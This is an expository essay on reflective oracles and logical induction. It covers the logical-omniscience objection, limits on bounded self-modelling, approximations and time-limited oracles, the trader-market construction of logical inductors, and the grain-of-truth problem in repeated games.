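In July 2015 Fallenstein and colleagues presented the reflective versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI at a conference. On their last slide they objected to their own model, writing "But the real world doesn't contain reflective oracles!" and adding that real systems will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict other predictors. The first objection matters little, since nobody meant to build a reflective oracle. The second is more serious, because an agent with a reflective oracle has hardly any such uncertainty.

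Demski and Garrabrant made the same objection in 2018 in MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, an essay on how an agent can represent a world that contains it. They wrote that agents with reflective oracles need unlimited processing power and are therefore logically omniscient. Such agents lack logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what an agent knows but that it has not yet worked out. A realistic agent might know the exact laws of physics and the exact starting state of its universe, and still have only a rough idea of what follows from them.

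### An opponent that hides in a calculation

Suppose an agent with a reflective oracle plays Matching Pennies as the first player, who wins if the choices match. Its opponent is an ordinary program that computes the digit of π in position 10¹⁰⁰, then plays heads if the digit is odd and tails if it is even. The program is short and deterministic, and the agent has its source code. But every known way of finding that digit takes more steps than any physical computer could complete.

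The agent wins every time. Its comparison machine E computes the opponent's move, however long that takes, then outputs 1 with certainty if heads would win and 0 with certainty if tails would, so the oracle's answer must match. The agent doesn't have to wait for E to finish, because it only queries the oracle about E and never runs it.

A person playing against the same program can do no better than treat its moves as coin tosses. They would assign a probability of 1/2 because they can't finish calculating its move. In the usual equilibrium of Matching Pennies, the probability of 1/2 describes the opponent's behavior, since the oracle replies at random. The model can represent that randomness, but not the uncertainty of a player who runs out of time.

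People rely on this kind of ignorance whenever they send a password over the internet. The public encryption key determines the private key, and the password stays secret only because nobody has time to work the private key out. An agent with a reflective oracle could find the private key by asking the oracle one question per bit.

Learning also depends on omniscience. To know how much an observation favours a hypothesis, a Bayesian reasoner must know how probable the hypothesis made that observation. As MIRI's essay points out, someone who can't work out what a belief implies doesn't know how much credit to give it. For example, a scientist who suspects that a stream of bits follows the digits of π from position 10¹⁰⁰ onwards could watch the stream for a lifetime without learning whether the bits confirmed the theory. The reflective inductor would know whether each bit confirmed the theory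 as it arrived.

The oracle doesn't reliably indicate whether a program ever halts. *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* deals with a simpler device with the same limit. The device takes any program that returns true, returns false or runs forever. If the program returns an answer, the device must give the same answer. If the program runs forever, the device can answer either true or false. The post proves that no program can reliably solve the halting problem with such a device.

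Even so, the device can immediately give the correct answer for any statement that a consistent set of axioms proves or disproves. The user asks it about a program that searches through every possible proof and returns true if it finds a proof of the statement, or false if it finds a proof of the negation. A reflective oracle can do the same, so its user can look up every theorem of any theory it accepts. The oracle's answer can be arbitrary only when the axioms neither prove nor disprove the statement.

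### A billion steps against a thousand

Perhaps a real agent could manage without omniscience by learning about itself the way it learns about everything else. The forum post *World-models containing self-models* argued for this approach. Its example is a learning program that predicts the next state of the world from the present state and its own action. One action brings a fairly large reward but forces the program to do nothing for the rest of the episode. The program learns what happens when it does nothing, but it never learns that this action will force it to do nothing, because its model doesn't cover its own choices. When it plans, it still assumes it will be free to act.

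To fix this, the author proposed a second model that predicts the next state from the present state alone, so its predictions reflect how the program itself tends to act. The author thought this left no great difficulty for computable agents.

Jessica Taylor disagreed in the comments, replying that the second model ignores the agent rather than representing it, so it can't predict what the agent will do from its source code. A hypothesis that did reason about the source code would have much less computation available than the agent. Suppose the agent considers every hypothesis up to l bits long and runs each for up to t steps. There are about 2ˡ such hypotheses, so the agent needs about 2ˡ × t steps, but each hypothesis has only t steps to predict what the agent will do. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, the agent takes about a billion steps, roughly a million times as many as each hypothesis gets.

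Soares had already shown that an agent like this is not among its own hypotheses. Taylor's argument adds the size of the gap. The agent runs every hypothesis, so it takes 2ˡ times as many steps as each one is allowed, and this ratio doubles with every bit added to the length limit. The argument also implies that faster hardware won't help, because if every hypothesis gets a thousand times as many steps, the agent takes a thousand times as many too.

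A hypothesis might still predict something about the agent without simulating it. For example, we can predict that a sorting program will put a million names in alphabetical order without knowing the names or running the program. But no theory explained when such shortcuts are reliable. Taylor thought the main unsolved part was "predicting aspects of large computations using a small amount of computing power". A reflective oracle avoids this problem because a call to it takes one step, however long the machine it is asked about would run. So the model does not show how a bounded agent could predict a computation too large for it to run.

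Reflective oracles also give no account of Vingean reflection, which is reasoning about an agent whose choices one can't work out in advance. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster, for example, can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. Taylor observed that when an agent uses a reflective oracle to predict a smarter agent, it can already see the probability of each of that agent's actions. A beginner with an oracle would therefore know the grandmaster's next move, or the exact odds of each move if the grandmaster randomises.

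The post's author answered that an agent that models itself only has to predict something as smart as itself. That reply deals with the grandmaster but not with the arithmetic, since the agent is still 2ˡ times too big for any of its own hypotheses. The two eventually agreed that logical uncertainty was the root of the problem. Another participant suggested that optimal predictors, Vanessa Kosoy's theory of good estimates under limited computing time, could replace the oracle for bounded agents.

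The same objection applies to ordinary decision theory, which also assumes omniscience. Fallenstein and colleagues conceded in their 2015 paper that the perfect Bayesian reasoner is unrealistic, but defended it as a "tractable first approximation" that underlies much of statistics, economics and computer science. This is a good defence for many purposes. For example, an economist modelling how two shops set prices loses little by assuming that both owners can do the calculations.

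The defence is weaker for a model of agents that predict one another, because the difficulty of prediction is part of the subject. MIRI's essay describes the gap between AIXI and embedded agents as a difference in kind. Embedded agents also face problems that AIXI never does, so approximate solutions to AIXI's problem are not enough for them.

### Guesses that settle in the end

A more technical reply is that a real machine can approximate the oracle, because at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Leike and colleagues, who proved this in 2016, compare the approximating program to an anytime algorithm. One can stop it at any moment and take its current answer, which will be close to correct if the program has run long enough. Wyeth and colleagues argue that this makes reflective oracles "at least distantly plausible" as a model of people. People have limited computing power, so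 their guesses about one another's guesses must stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one way to model where they stop.

The program puts all questions in a fixed order. At stage k it has a table of replies to the first k questions, each a probability that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. It tests the table by running each machine in those questions for k steps, using the table to answer their oracle calls. The table fails if some machine has already output 1 with probability above its threshold but the table's reply isn't 1, and similarly for outputs of 0. If the table passes, the program adds the next question and refines the existing replies slightly. If no way of extending the table passes, the program goes back and tries another table.

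At k = 10 there are about 10³⁰ possible tables, although the search need not visit them all. Because the number of tables is finite at every stage, the program can return to each stage only finitely often. Its replies therefore eventually settle, and Leike and colleagues prove that they converge to a reflective oracle.

The π program shows how limited this is in practice. It is short, so a question about it can come early in the list. But the test runs it for only k steps, and the program outputs nothing until k reaches the full length of the calculation. Until then, its output can't contradict any reply, so the search keeps whichever reply it tried first. If that reply is wrong, the search corrects it only after something like 10¹⁰⁰ stages, by going back to where the question entered the list and discarding everything it built on the mistake.

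The temporary reply isn't a sensible estimate either. If the table gives the probability as 0 or 1, the agent will act as though it knew the digit. If the table gives 1/2, that is only because of the order in which the search happens to try things. A player who can't compute the digit needs a reason to choose 1/2, and this algorithm doesn't provide one.

No program can calculate, for every question, how long the approximation must run to come within 1/3 of the oracle's true probability of replying 1. The proof is another diagonal argument. If such a program existed, a machine could use it to find the waiting time for the question of whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2. The machine could then run the approximation for that long and output the opposite of the reply it finds. This machine always halts and uses no randomness, so its output is certain, and the oracle's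 reply must be certain too. An estimate within 1/3 is enough to distinguish 0 from 1, so the machine outputs the opposite of the oracle's reply. But the oracle's reply must match the machine's output, which is a contradiction.

Leike and colleagues note that a similar argument shows that reflective oracles are not computable, so the missing time limit is unavoidable. The definition of limit computability allows this, since Kusum specifies that the approximations need not converge at a computable rate.

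We can also approximate the answer to the halting problem in this sense, by guessing that a program will run forever and changing the guess if it stops. Each guess changes at most once and ends up correct, but this method doesn't let us determine whether any given program halts.

Approximation also makes it harder for agents to share an oracle. Suppose the two hunters in the Stag Hunt run the same approximation, but one stops at stage 1,000 and the other at stage 2,000. The program may have changed its replies in between, so one hunter could go after the stag while the other hunts hare.

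Wyeth and colleagues prove that some limit-computable strategies come ever closer to equilibrium play over the course of any computable game. But each move is computable only in the limit, so the player has to wait for an approximation to settle before moving and can't tell when it has settled. The reply also doesn't cover every reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues point out that any probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle, so some oracles are too complex for any program to approximate.

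Recent work has mostly accepted the limitation. Wyeth acknowledged it in the title of his 2025 post, *Unbounded Embedded Agency*. Kusum (2026) starts from a fixed reflective oracle and asks what a predictor with access to it can learn.

### Finite sets of questions

One could also reply that an agent doesn't need to know what every program will do. The method that turned the self-confirming machine into a three-player game works for any finite, self-contained set of questions. If there are n questions and each machine makes at most B calls to the oracle, Fallenstein and colleagues' game has n(2B + 1) players.

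Each question still has one main player, but it now has B copiers instead of one, because a machine may ask the same question up to B times and needs fresh randomness each time. With n = 10 and B = 3, that makes 10 main players, 30 copiers and 30 players that ensure the copiers copy correctly, or 70 in all. Even Matching Pennies needs ten players, since it involves two questions and each comparison runs the opponent twice.

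A main player who chooses 1 earns, on average, the probability that its machine outputs 1. That probability depends on the oracle's replies to the machine, which in turn depend on what other main players do. Suppose the first machine queries the oracle about the second, the second about the third, and the third about the first. The three replies must then be settled together. To answer one query, a solver must find replies that are consistent for every machine the query might lead to.

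The construction doesn't avoid the work of running the machines either. To write down the payoffs, the solver must compute what each machine would output for every possible pattern of replies. If one of the ten machines is the π program, one of the payoffs depends on whether the digit is odd, so the solver has to calculate the digit. In general, the solver must do at least as much computation as all the machines in the set.

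That is not a problem for a theorist who studies a small game from outside. An agent inside the game can't do the same, for the reason Taylor gave. It would have to be bigger than all the machines it was asking about, and one of those machines may contain an agent just like it. A learner such as reflective AIXI treats every machine as a hypothesis, so no finite set of questions is enough for it.

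### Oracles with a time limit

Alex Appel tried a compromise in *Resource limited reflective oracles* (2018). Appel's oracle has to be right only about programs that finish within a time limit and that call the oracle only about programs within the same limit. It can give any answer about all other programs.

Appel shows that the obvious way to limit the oracle fails. It would attach a number n to each question and require correct replies only about programs whose running time is at most some fixed polynomial in n. For any program A that halts after a very long time, one can write an emulator that runs A for n steps. If A has finished, the emulator returns A's output. If not, it asks the oracle what the emulator would return for 2ⁿ instead of n. Writing down 2ⁿ takes only about n steps, so the emulator stays within the limit for every n. If n starts at 10, it becomes 1,024 at the first call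 and a number with 309 digits at the second. Since n soon exceeds A's running time, the oracle would have to be right about every program that halts.

Appel solves this by not allowing n to increase along a chain of calls. All the programs in the chain then share one limit, and only finitely many questions are short enough to fit within it. An equilibrium among those questions determines the oracle's answers, so a program can compute this oracle, unlike a full reflective oracle.

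The limited oracle is still very powerful. Appel's first theorem is that a user can obtain the result of any computation that fits into an amount of memory roughly equal to the time limit, however many steps the computation takes. A machine does a few steps, writes down its state, and queries the oracle for the output of a machine that starts from that state. That machine does the same, and so on. Appel compares this to people passing a sheet of paper down a line, each doing a little of the work. A computation with 100 bits of memory can run for about 10³⁰ steps before it starts to repeat itself, but the user obtains the result in a time roughly proportional to the number of bits.

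The second theorem covers searches. Suppose a user wants to know whether any 100-bit string solves a puzzle, and checking a single string is quick. The user describes a machine that picks a string at random and outputs 1 if that string solves the puzzle. The machine outputs 1 with probability at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ if a solution exists and with probability 0 otherwise, so one call to the oracle with a threshold of 2⁻¹⁰¹ settles the question.

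Appel calls this "a step down from true omniscience". The step is small, because the oracle's user still learns the results of computations far longer than any it could run itself. Supplying the oracle also remains an enormous job. There are about a million possible 20-bit questions, and answering them all with the game of Fallenstein and colleagues would take about three million players, even if each machine made only one call.

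The limited oracle doesn't help a weak agent reason about a strong one either. It gives the exact odds of the other agent's actions if that agent stays within the time limit, but it can give any answer if the agent exceeds the limit. Either way, the weak agent lacks the partial but reliable knowledge that the chess beginner has about a player whose moves the beginner can't predict.

Appel presented the theorems as very preliminary, the result of about two hours' work. A commenter found the proof of the first theorem unclear and thought the argument for the oracle's existence was not yet rigorous, though probably fixable. The commenter also wanted an upper bound on the oracle's power. Appel expected the oracle to allow a reflective version of AIXItl, Hutter's variant of AIXI with limits on the length and running time of programs, but left the construction for later.

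*Bounded oracle induction* uses a time-limited oracle to rebuild logical induction, a 2016 method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities come from a market in which programs with limited running time place bets. The market queries the oracle about its own prices, so the oracle has to cover programs that run longer than the ones placing bets.

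## 2016: logical induction, a computable reasoner about itself

An agent that can't work out everything that follows from its beliefs needs some way to assign probabilities to mathematical facts. In September 2016, five researchers at MIRI proposed one in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016). The paper describes an ordinary program that assigns a probability to every statement of arithmetic, including statements about its own probabilities, and revises its assignments as it computes.

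### Where the idea came from

The documents don't show that logical induction grew out of dissatisfaction with reflective oracles. Garrabrant and colleagues start from a much older problem, and they don't mention reflective oracles in their introduction or their survey of related work. However, two of the five authors, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, had worked on reflective oracles, and their 2015 slides with Fallenstein ended with a call for uncertainty about mathematical facts.

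Probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as likely as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because every statement implies every mathematical truth. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the recognition of this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

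"Logical Induction" cites many other predecessors. It takes its notion of coherent probabilities for logical sentences from Haim Gaifman's 1964 work, its general framework from a 2012 paper by Abram Demski, and its way of combining many simple programs from Solomonoff. Its central idea comes from the philosophers Ian Hacking (1967) and Ellery Eells (1990), who wanted a weaker version of the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out, and the classical argument for following the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept one. Eells noted that this standard is too strict, because a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that you don't can construct a Dutch book against you.

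MIRI's researchers had also been working on logical uncertainty directly. Earlier in 2016, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and others proposed a weaker condition called inductive coherence. Two more papers from the same year were attempts to define precisely what probabilities a reasoner should give to unknown digits of π. The two lines of work therefore had researchers in common, as well as addressing the same problem.

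Logical induction answers an objection to reflective oracles, but later accounts also suggest that it would have been developed without them. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), describes a reasoner that watches mathematicians at work and guesses which claims they will eventually prove. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) names the older problem in its title. MIRI's 2018 essay on world-models moves from reflective oracles to omniscience to logical induction, but that is the order of an explanation written two years afterwards.

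### Why updating on proofs is not enough

MIRI's essay explains why a reasoner can't just start with computable probabilities for mathematical statements and update them by Bayes' rule whenever someone finds a proof. No computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a theory as rich as arithmetic, so any computable starting point is wrong somewhere. As more theorems are proved, its probabilities can swing back and forth forever.

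Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the Dutch book test instead. They require only that no efficient program can make unlimited money from the reasoner while risking a limited amount, rather than that nobody could construct a set of winning bets against it.

### Shares, prices and traders

Every logical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices of these shares. If a share costs 30 cents on some day, the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 0.3 that day.

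The reasoner also receives theorems from a deductive process, a program that publishes a growing list of proved statements. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. The aim is to have good prices for statements long before the proofs arrive.

A trader is a program that bets against the prices by placing orders each day to buy or sell shares. Its orders can depend on all prices so far, including that day's. Garrabrant and colleagues require a trader to be efficiently computable, meaning that the time it takes to write its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. They also require its orders to change continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

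In one example from "Logical Induction", a share of "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, a share of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents, and a share of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, costs 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2", sells three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and sells one of Goldbach's conjecture, at a net cost of $2.47. These holdings are worth $3 if the conjecture is true and $4 if it is false, so the trader gains at least 53 cents without knowing which is the case.

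Because we don't yet know which sentences are true, we value a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world on day n is any way of labelling all sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published by day n. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, is bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

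Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one a day. If the theorem is published on day 10, the trader never has more than $5 at risk. By day 1,000 it has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000, and its gains keep growing, so it exploits the market.

A trader can profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Let A and B be two such sentences, and suppose "A or B" is a theorem. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5. Once "A or B" is published, at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

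### A digit that comes up one time in ten

Consider a sequence of sentences, each stating that a particular digit of π is a 7. The positions grow so fast that no efficient program can predict the digits, though the deductive process eventually settles each sentence. About one sentence in ten is true. What happens if the market price of each is 5 cents?

On average, a 5-cent share pays 10 cents, so 1,000 of them cost $50 and pay about $100. But exploitation also requires that the trader's possible losses be limited. A trader that bought a new share every day would hold more and more undecided shares, and in some plausible world all of them are worthless. The trader in the proof therefore never holds more than one share's worth of bets that it hasn't yet confirmed are settled. It waits for the deductive process to settle earlier bets before it buys more.

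Its undecided bets can then reduce its worth by at most $1. If, from some point on, at least 8 per cent of the digits it bets on are sevens, it has made at least 3 cents per share, minus that dollar. After 1,000 shares it is at least $29 ahead, whatever the undecided digits turn out to be, and its potential gain is unlimited. The market is therefore not a logical inductor.

If the price were 20 cents, a trader could profit similarly by selling. Prices must approach 10 cents to prevent both strategies from profiting. The market reaches the right probability for a digit it can't compute, which is what the player in the previous section's game of Matching Pennies needed.

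### How the program finds each day's prices

A logical inductor has to withstand infinitely many traders, and its prices affect their orders. Garrabrant and colleagues deal with this in three steps.

"Logical Induction" first lists all efficient traders by pairing every program with every permitted time limit. If a program fails to produce valid orders in time, it makes no trade that day. Only the first n traders on the list take part on day n.

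The program next gives each trader a budget. For every whole number b, it makes a version of the trader and scales down that version's orders whenever they could bring its total losses above b dollars in some plausible world. If the original trader exploits the market, its losses are bounded, so a large enough budget never restricts it, and the version with that budget also exploits the market.

The program then combines all the versions into one large trader, called a trading firm. The version of trader k with budget b gets weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so all the other versions together can lose at most $2, which isn't enough to cancel the unlimited gains of a successful one. If any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm does too, so the program only has to find prices that keep the firm from exploiting the market.

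To find them, imagine adjusting each price by adding the number of shares the firm would buy at current prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, and keeping the result between 0 and 1. Suppose there is only one sentence, and at price x the firm buys 0.2 − 2x shares. At 0.05 it buys 0.1 shares, so the adjustment raises the price to 0.15. At 0.15 it sells 0.1 shares, which returns the price to 0.05. At 0.10 it makes no trade, so the price stays the same.

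Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a resting point for any number of sentences if orders vary continuously with prices. At a resting point, the firm buys a share only if it already costs $1 and sells one only if it costs nothing, so it can't profit from either trade in any world.

As the example shows, repeating the adjustment may never reach the resting point, and the resting point may involve irrational numbers. The program therefore searches through lists of rational prices until it finds a list at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. The firm's gains over all days then add up to less than $1, so it doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

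The existence proof for reflective oracles also uses a fixed-point theorem, but it must determine the oracle's answers to infinitely many questions at once. In logical induction, each day's problem involves only the finitely many sentences that the firm might trade. An ordinary program can solve it, and the day's prices can be approximate.

### What the criterion implies

All the other properties follow from the fact that no efficient trader exploits the market. Each proof shows that if the prices lacked the property, some trader could make money from the failure.

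The price of each sentence converges, because if it kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems at $1 and refutable statements at $0.

The market can also assign high prices to theorems before anyone proves them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but runs for a very long time, and there is no general proof that its output is always one of these numbers. One can still prove this for each input by running the program. If the proof takes a day for input 1, ten days for input 2 and a hundred for input 3, the proofs fall further behind with each input. Yet the price on day n of the statement about input n approaches $1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after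 checking enough of them.

The market's prices also come to reflect how statements relate. Even if they don't indicate whether the program will output 0, 1 or 2, the prices for the three possibilities approach a total of $1.

*Calibration* means that, of the statements a reasoner calls 80 per cent likely, about 80 per cent are true. A logical inductor achieves this in the long run whenever the proportion of true statements settles down. In another of the paper's examples, it might not settle. The first statement depends on whether one distant digit of π is even, the next ten all depend on a second digit, the next hundred on a third, and so on. The right price for each statement is about 50 cents, but a reasoner who assigns that price may see a billion statements in a row come out true, and so look badly calibrated. In such cases Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that the average error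 returns to around zero infinitely often. They prove that it converges to zero if the outcome of each statement is available to the market before the next is priced.

*Self-knowledge* concerns statements about the market's own prices. An example is the statement, considered on day n, that the price of some sentence that day is between 60 and 70 cents. In the long run, the market gives such a statement a probability close to 1 if the price is clearly inside the range and close to 0 if it is clearly outside. The margin that counts as "clearly" shrinks over time.

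*Trust in later beliefs* means that the market treats its later prices as better informed than today's, before those prices are known. This trust has two parts. First, today's price for a sentence approaches today's estimate of its price on a chosen later day, so the market does not price a sentence low while predicting that the price will rise. Second, if we condition on a sentence's later price being above 95 cents, today's conditional probability for the sentence is at least about 0.95, even if the sentence otherwise looks unlikely today.

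One exception is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on some later day is below 50 cents. If that price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so the market should not rely on the later price. The theorem allows for this by using a gradual cut-off instead of a sharp one.

The market learns not to expect programs that run forever to stop within any computable time limit, however fast that limit grows. If it uses Peano arithmetic, it also learns not to expect a proof of a contradiction from the axioms within any computable length. But its price for the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent stays below $1 even in the limit, because the axioms can't prove that statement.

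### The liar sentence and the liar machine

A reflective oracle deals with the liar machine by answering at random. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a similar problem for the market with a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A trader should buy if the price is 40 cents, because the sentence is then true, and sell if the price is 60 cents, because it is then false.

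If traders switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance their orders. But orders vary continuously with price, so any trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 makes no trade at some price in between. For a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, the prices converge to 50 cents, or to 80 cents if the sentences mention 80 cents instead.

The numbers match the oracle's. A liar machine that queries the oracle with a threshold of 0.8 outputs 1 with probability 0.8, and the proportion of sentences priced at 80 cents that are true keeps returning to about 80 per cent.

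But the market is deterministic, unlike the machine's output. On any given day, the price is a definite fraction slightly above or below 80 cents, and the sentence is either true or false. Anyone can find out which by running the program to the end of that day. The efficient traders can't profit from the difference because their orders hardly respond to such small changes in price. Their limited precision plays the role that randomness played for the oracle.

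Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who has a very accurate brain scanner and asks how confident you are that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80 per cent. If you become sure that you will, you should become less sure, and if you become sure that you won't, you should become more confident that you will. Your confidence ends up so close to 80 per cent that you can't guess what the scanner will show. An embedded agent's version of randomness may well be more like this uncertainty about itself than like a coin inside an oracle.

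One advantage of the oracle is that its answer to the liar machine is exactly right from the start, whereas the market's prices are only guaranteed to become right eventually.

### Which objections it meets

Logical induction answers the omniscience objection best. An agent with a reflective oracle always beats an opponent that bases its move on a distant digit of π. A logical inductor that faces a long series of such opponents, each using a more distant digit, learns to assign a probability of about 1/2 to each one playing heads. When the deductive process reaches a digit, the probability moves to 0 or 1. But the guarantee covers only the series as a whole, so for a single game based on the digit in position 10¹⁰⁰, it doesn't constrain the inductor's probability at the time of the game.

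The theory also addresses Taylor's point that an agent that runs every hypothesis is vastly larger than any of them. The program that sets the prices does much more computation than any trader, but a trader doesn't have to simulate the market because it takes the prices as input. It needs only enough time to find one flaw in them. Together, the market and traders form a reasoner that can predict features of computations much longer than any it has run, which Taylor had considered the unsolved part of the problem.

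For similar reasons, the trust theorem is closer to a chess beginner's view of a grandmaster than the oracle is. The market expects its later prices to be better informed, but can't yet tell what they will be. However, the theorem is about the market's own future, so applying it to a different and smarter agent would take further argument.

The reflective version of Solomonoff induction assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the machines it considers. Logical induction needs no such assumption, because its traders don't have to be theories of the world. If "A" and "not A" together cost 80 cents, a trader can buy both and collect $1, whatever A means. Logical induction guarantees that no efficient trader gets rich, even if no trader or combination of traders describes the truth.

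Logical induction can also do some of what Solomonoff's method does. If we add an uninterpreted symbol to the language for each bit of data, the limiting prices give every sequence of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives it. Only the limiting prices have this property, and the program approaches them without ever reaching them.

Since the program is computable, a computable world can contain it, and it can reason about another logical inductor as it would about any other program. Two agents could also share a logical inductor by copying its code, which requires much less than sharing an oracle. They would still have to use prices from the same day, since prices change.

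Logical induction does almost nothing to answer the objection about equilibrium selection. A sentence can be defined to be true exactly when its own price on day n is above 50 cents. If the price is 99 cents, the sentence is true, and if it is 1 cent, the sentence is false. The market is nearly right either way, and the criterion seems to allow both prices. The program stops at the first suitable list of prices it finds, so the order of the search can decide between them. That order is visible in the code, but this makes the choice no better justified. Two stag hunters who rely on such prices to predict each other could still both end up hunting hare because the search happened to reach that answer first.

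### What it costs

Garrabrant and colleagues say that nobody should try to use their program, and they call its running time "abysmal". To test one list of prices, the program checks the firm's gains under every way of labelling the traded sentences true or false. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 sentences, and the program may have to test an enormous number of lists each day.

The guarantees don't constrain prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a market could set every price to zero on day 23 and still be a logical inductor. The same is true of the first billion days, because a trader can make only a finite profit from nonsense prices over any finite period. This is a more serious objection than slowness alone, which is weak for the same reason it was weak against the oracle.

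The digit example shows how long the wait can be. The trader that corrects a price of 5 cents buys again only after the deductive process has settled its earlier bets. If the digits lie far enough out, it might make one purchase in the lifetime of the universe, and its profits are unlimited only because it can trade forever.

We also cannot compute in general how long to wait. Suppose a program could tell us, for any sentence and any level below $1, a day after which the sentence's price must be above that level if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a level that the price is still below after the given day. If the sentence is not a theorem, its price stays below some level under $1 in the limit, so the second search eventually succeeds. One of the two searches would therefore always end, but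 no program can decide theoremhood for arithmetic, so no program can supply the waiting times. Approximations to a reflective oracle have the same defect. Logical induction improves on them because its prices come to reflect efficiently recognisable patterns long before they reach their final values.

The reasoner must also give up one natural kind of learning. Gaifman had suggested that someone who sees more and more cases of a general claim, without exception, should become certain of the claim as the cases come to cover every number, but a logical inductor may not. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a proof by Will Sawin and Demski that no computable method can combine this property with a weak form of coherence and openness about unproved statements, so the limitation comes from computability rather than from this particular design.

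The criterion also leaves open details that affect how a logical inductor behaves. The order in which the program lists the traders affects how soon each has any influence, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that the running time isn't well defined until this order and the order of the search are fixed. Different logical inductors agree in the limit about everything the axioms prove or refute, but they can disagree forever about the rest. The criterion is also defined relative to one deductive process, so a program could satisfy it for one stream of theorems and fail on another. The construction is more general, because it produces a logical inductor for any deductive process.

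The largest gap is that logical induction is a theory of belief and doesn't specify how an agent should choose actions. The program also spreads its computation over whatever the traders bet on, whether or not a decision depends on it. Reflective oracles did come with a rule for action, since the agent had a function that gave the outcome of each option.

Demski and Garrabrant show how hard it is to do without that function. An agent that knows its own source code can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

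If the agent proved the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", it would take the $5. The statement would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make that statement true, then the system can prove the statement. So an agent with enough time finds the proof and takes the $5.

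Replacing proofs with market prices doesn't obviously help. The natural way to estimate what the $10 would bring is to divide the price of "I take the $10 and gain by it" by the price of "I take the $10". If the agent is almost sure to take the $5, both prices are tiny, and small errors in them can change the ratio enormously. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an early market whose prices don't yet reflect how "and" works for two sentences. It might price them jointly at 12 cents and one of them alone at 1 cent, which would make the conditional probability 1,200 per cent. They cap such values at 1, but a cap doesn't make the estimate sensible. And if the agent never takes the $10, it never sees what would have happened, so no trader can profit by correcting the mistake.

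## From 2016: the true world must be among the hypotheses

Logical induction works without any hypothesis that describes the world, but it has no rule for choosing actions. Agents with a reflective oracle have such a rule, and several theorems show that groups of them learn to play well against one another. Those theorems assume realizability, which means that each agent gives positive probability to its true environment, including its opponents. This condition is hard to satisfy in games, and reflective oracles made it possible in general for the first time.

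### A set of strategies that contains its own best responses

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat one game forever, see each other's moves and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They proved that play comes close to a Nash equilibrium if every player starts with a "grain of truth", meaning some positive probability on the strategies the others actually use. It is hard to find a set of strategies that allows this, because the set must contain the best responses to beliefs about which of its strategies the other players use.

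Leike and colleagues use the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to show how easily a set of strategies fails. Their set starts with all strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the opponent defects, then defect forever", along with the version that has no final round t. A player who is sure that its opponent uses one of these should cooperate until it expects a defection soon, and defect from then on. That strategy has the same form, so the set works. But if the set also includes tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response to beliefs about the set is no longer in it. Admitting every possible strategy doesn't help either, because there are uncountably many and, as Wyeth and colleagues note, one usually can't define a useful prior over them.

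For 22 years, theorists had only small examples like this one. The reflective class is far larger. It contains everything that machines with one fixed reflective oracle can do, including every computable strategy. Leike and colleagues proved that it also contains the best responses to beliefs about the class.

The proof shows that a machine with the oracle can do everything a Bayesian player must do. The player forms its beliefs by averaging over all the environments in the class, and updates them by dividing by the probability that this average assigned to the history so far. The machine gets that probability by querying the oracle about the machine itself. This isn't circular, because the query concerns a shorter history than the one the machine is working on.

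The player must then pick the best action. Rewards in the distant future count for little, so the machine can calculate the value of each action to any precision. But if two actions are exactly equal in value, no amount of precision will establish this. The machine therefore leaves the comparison to the oracle, as the one-shot agents of 2015 did.

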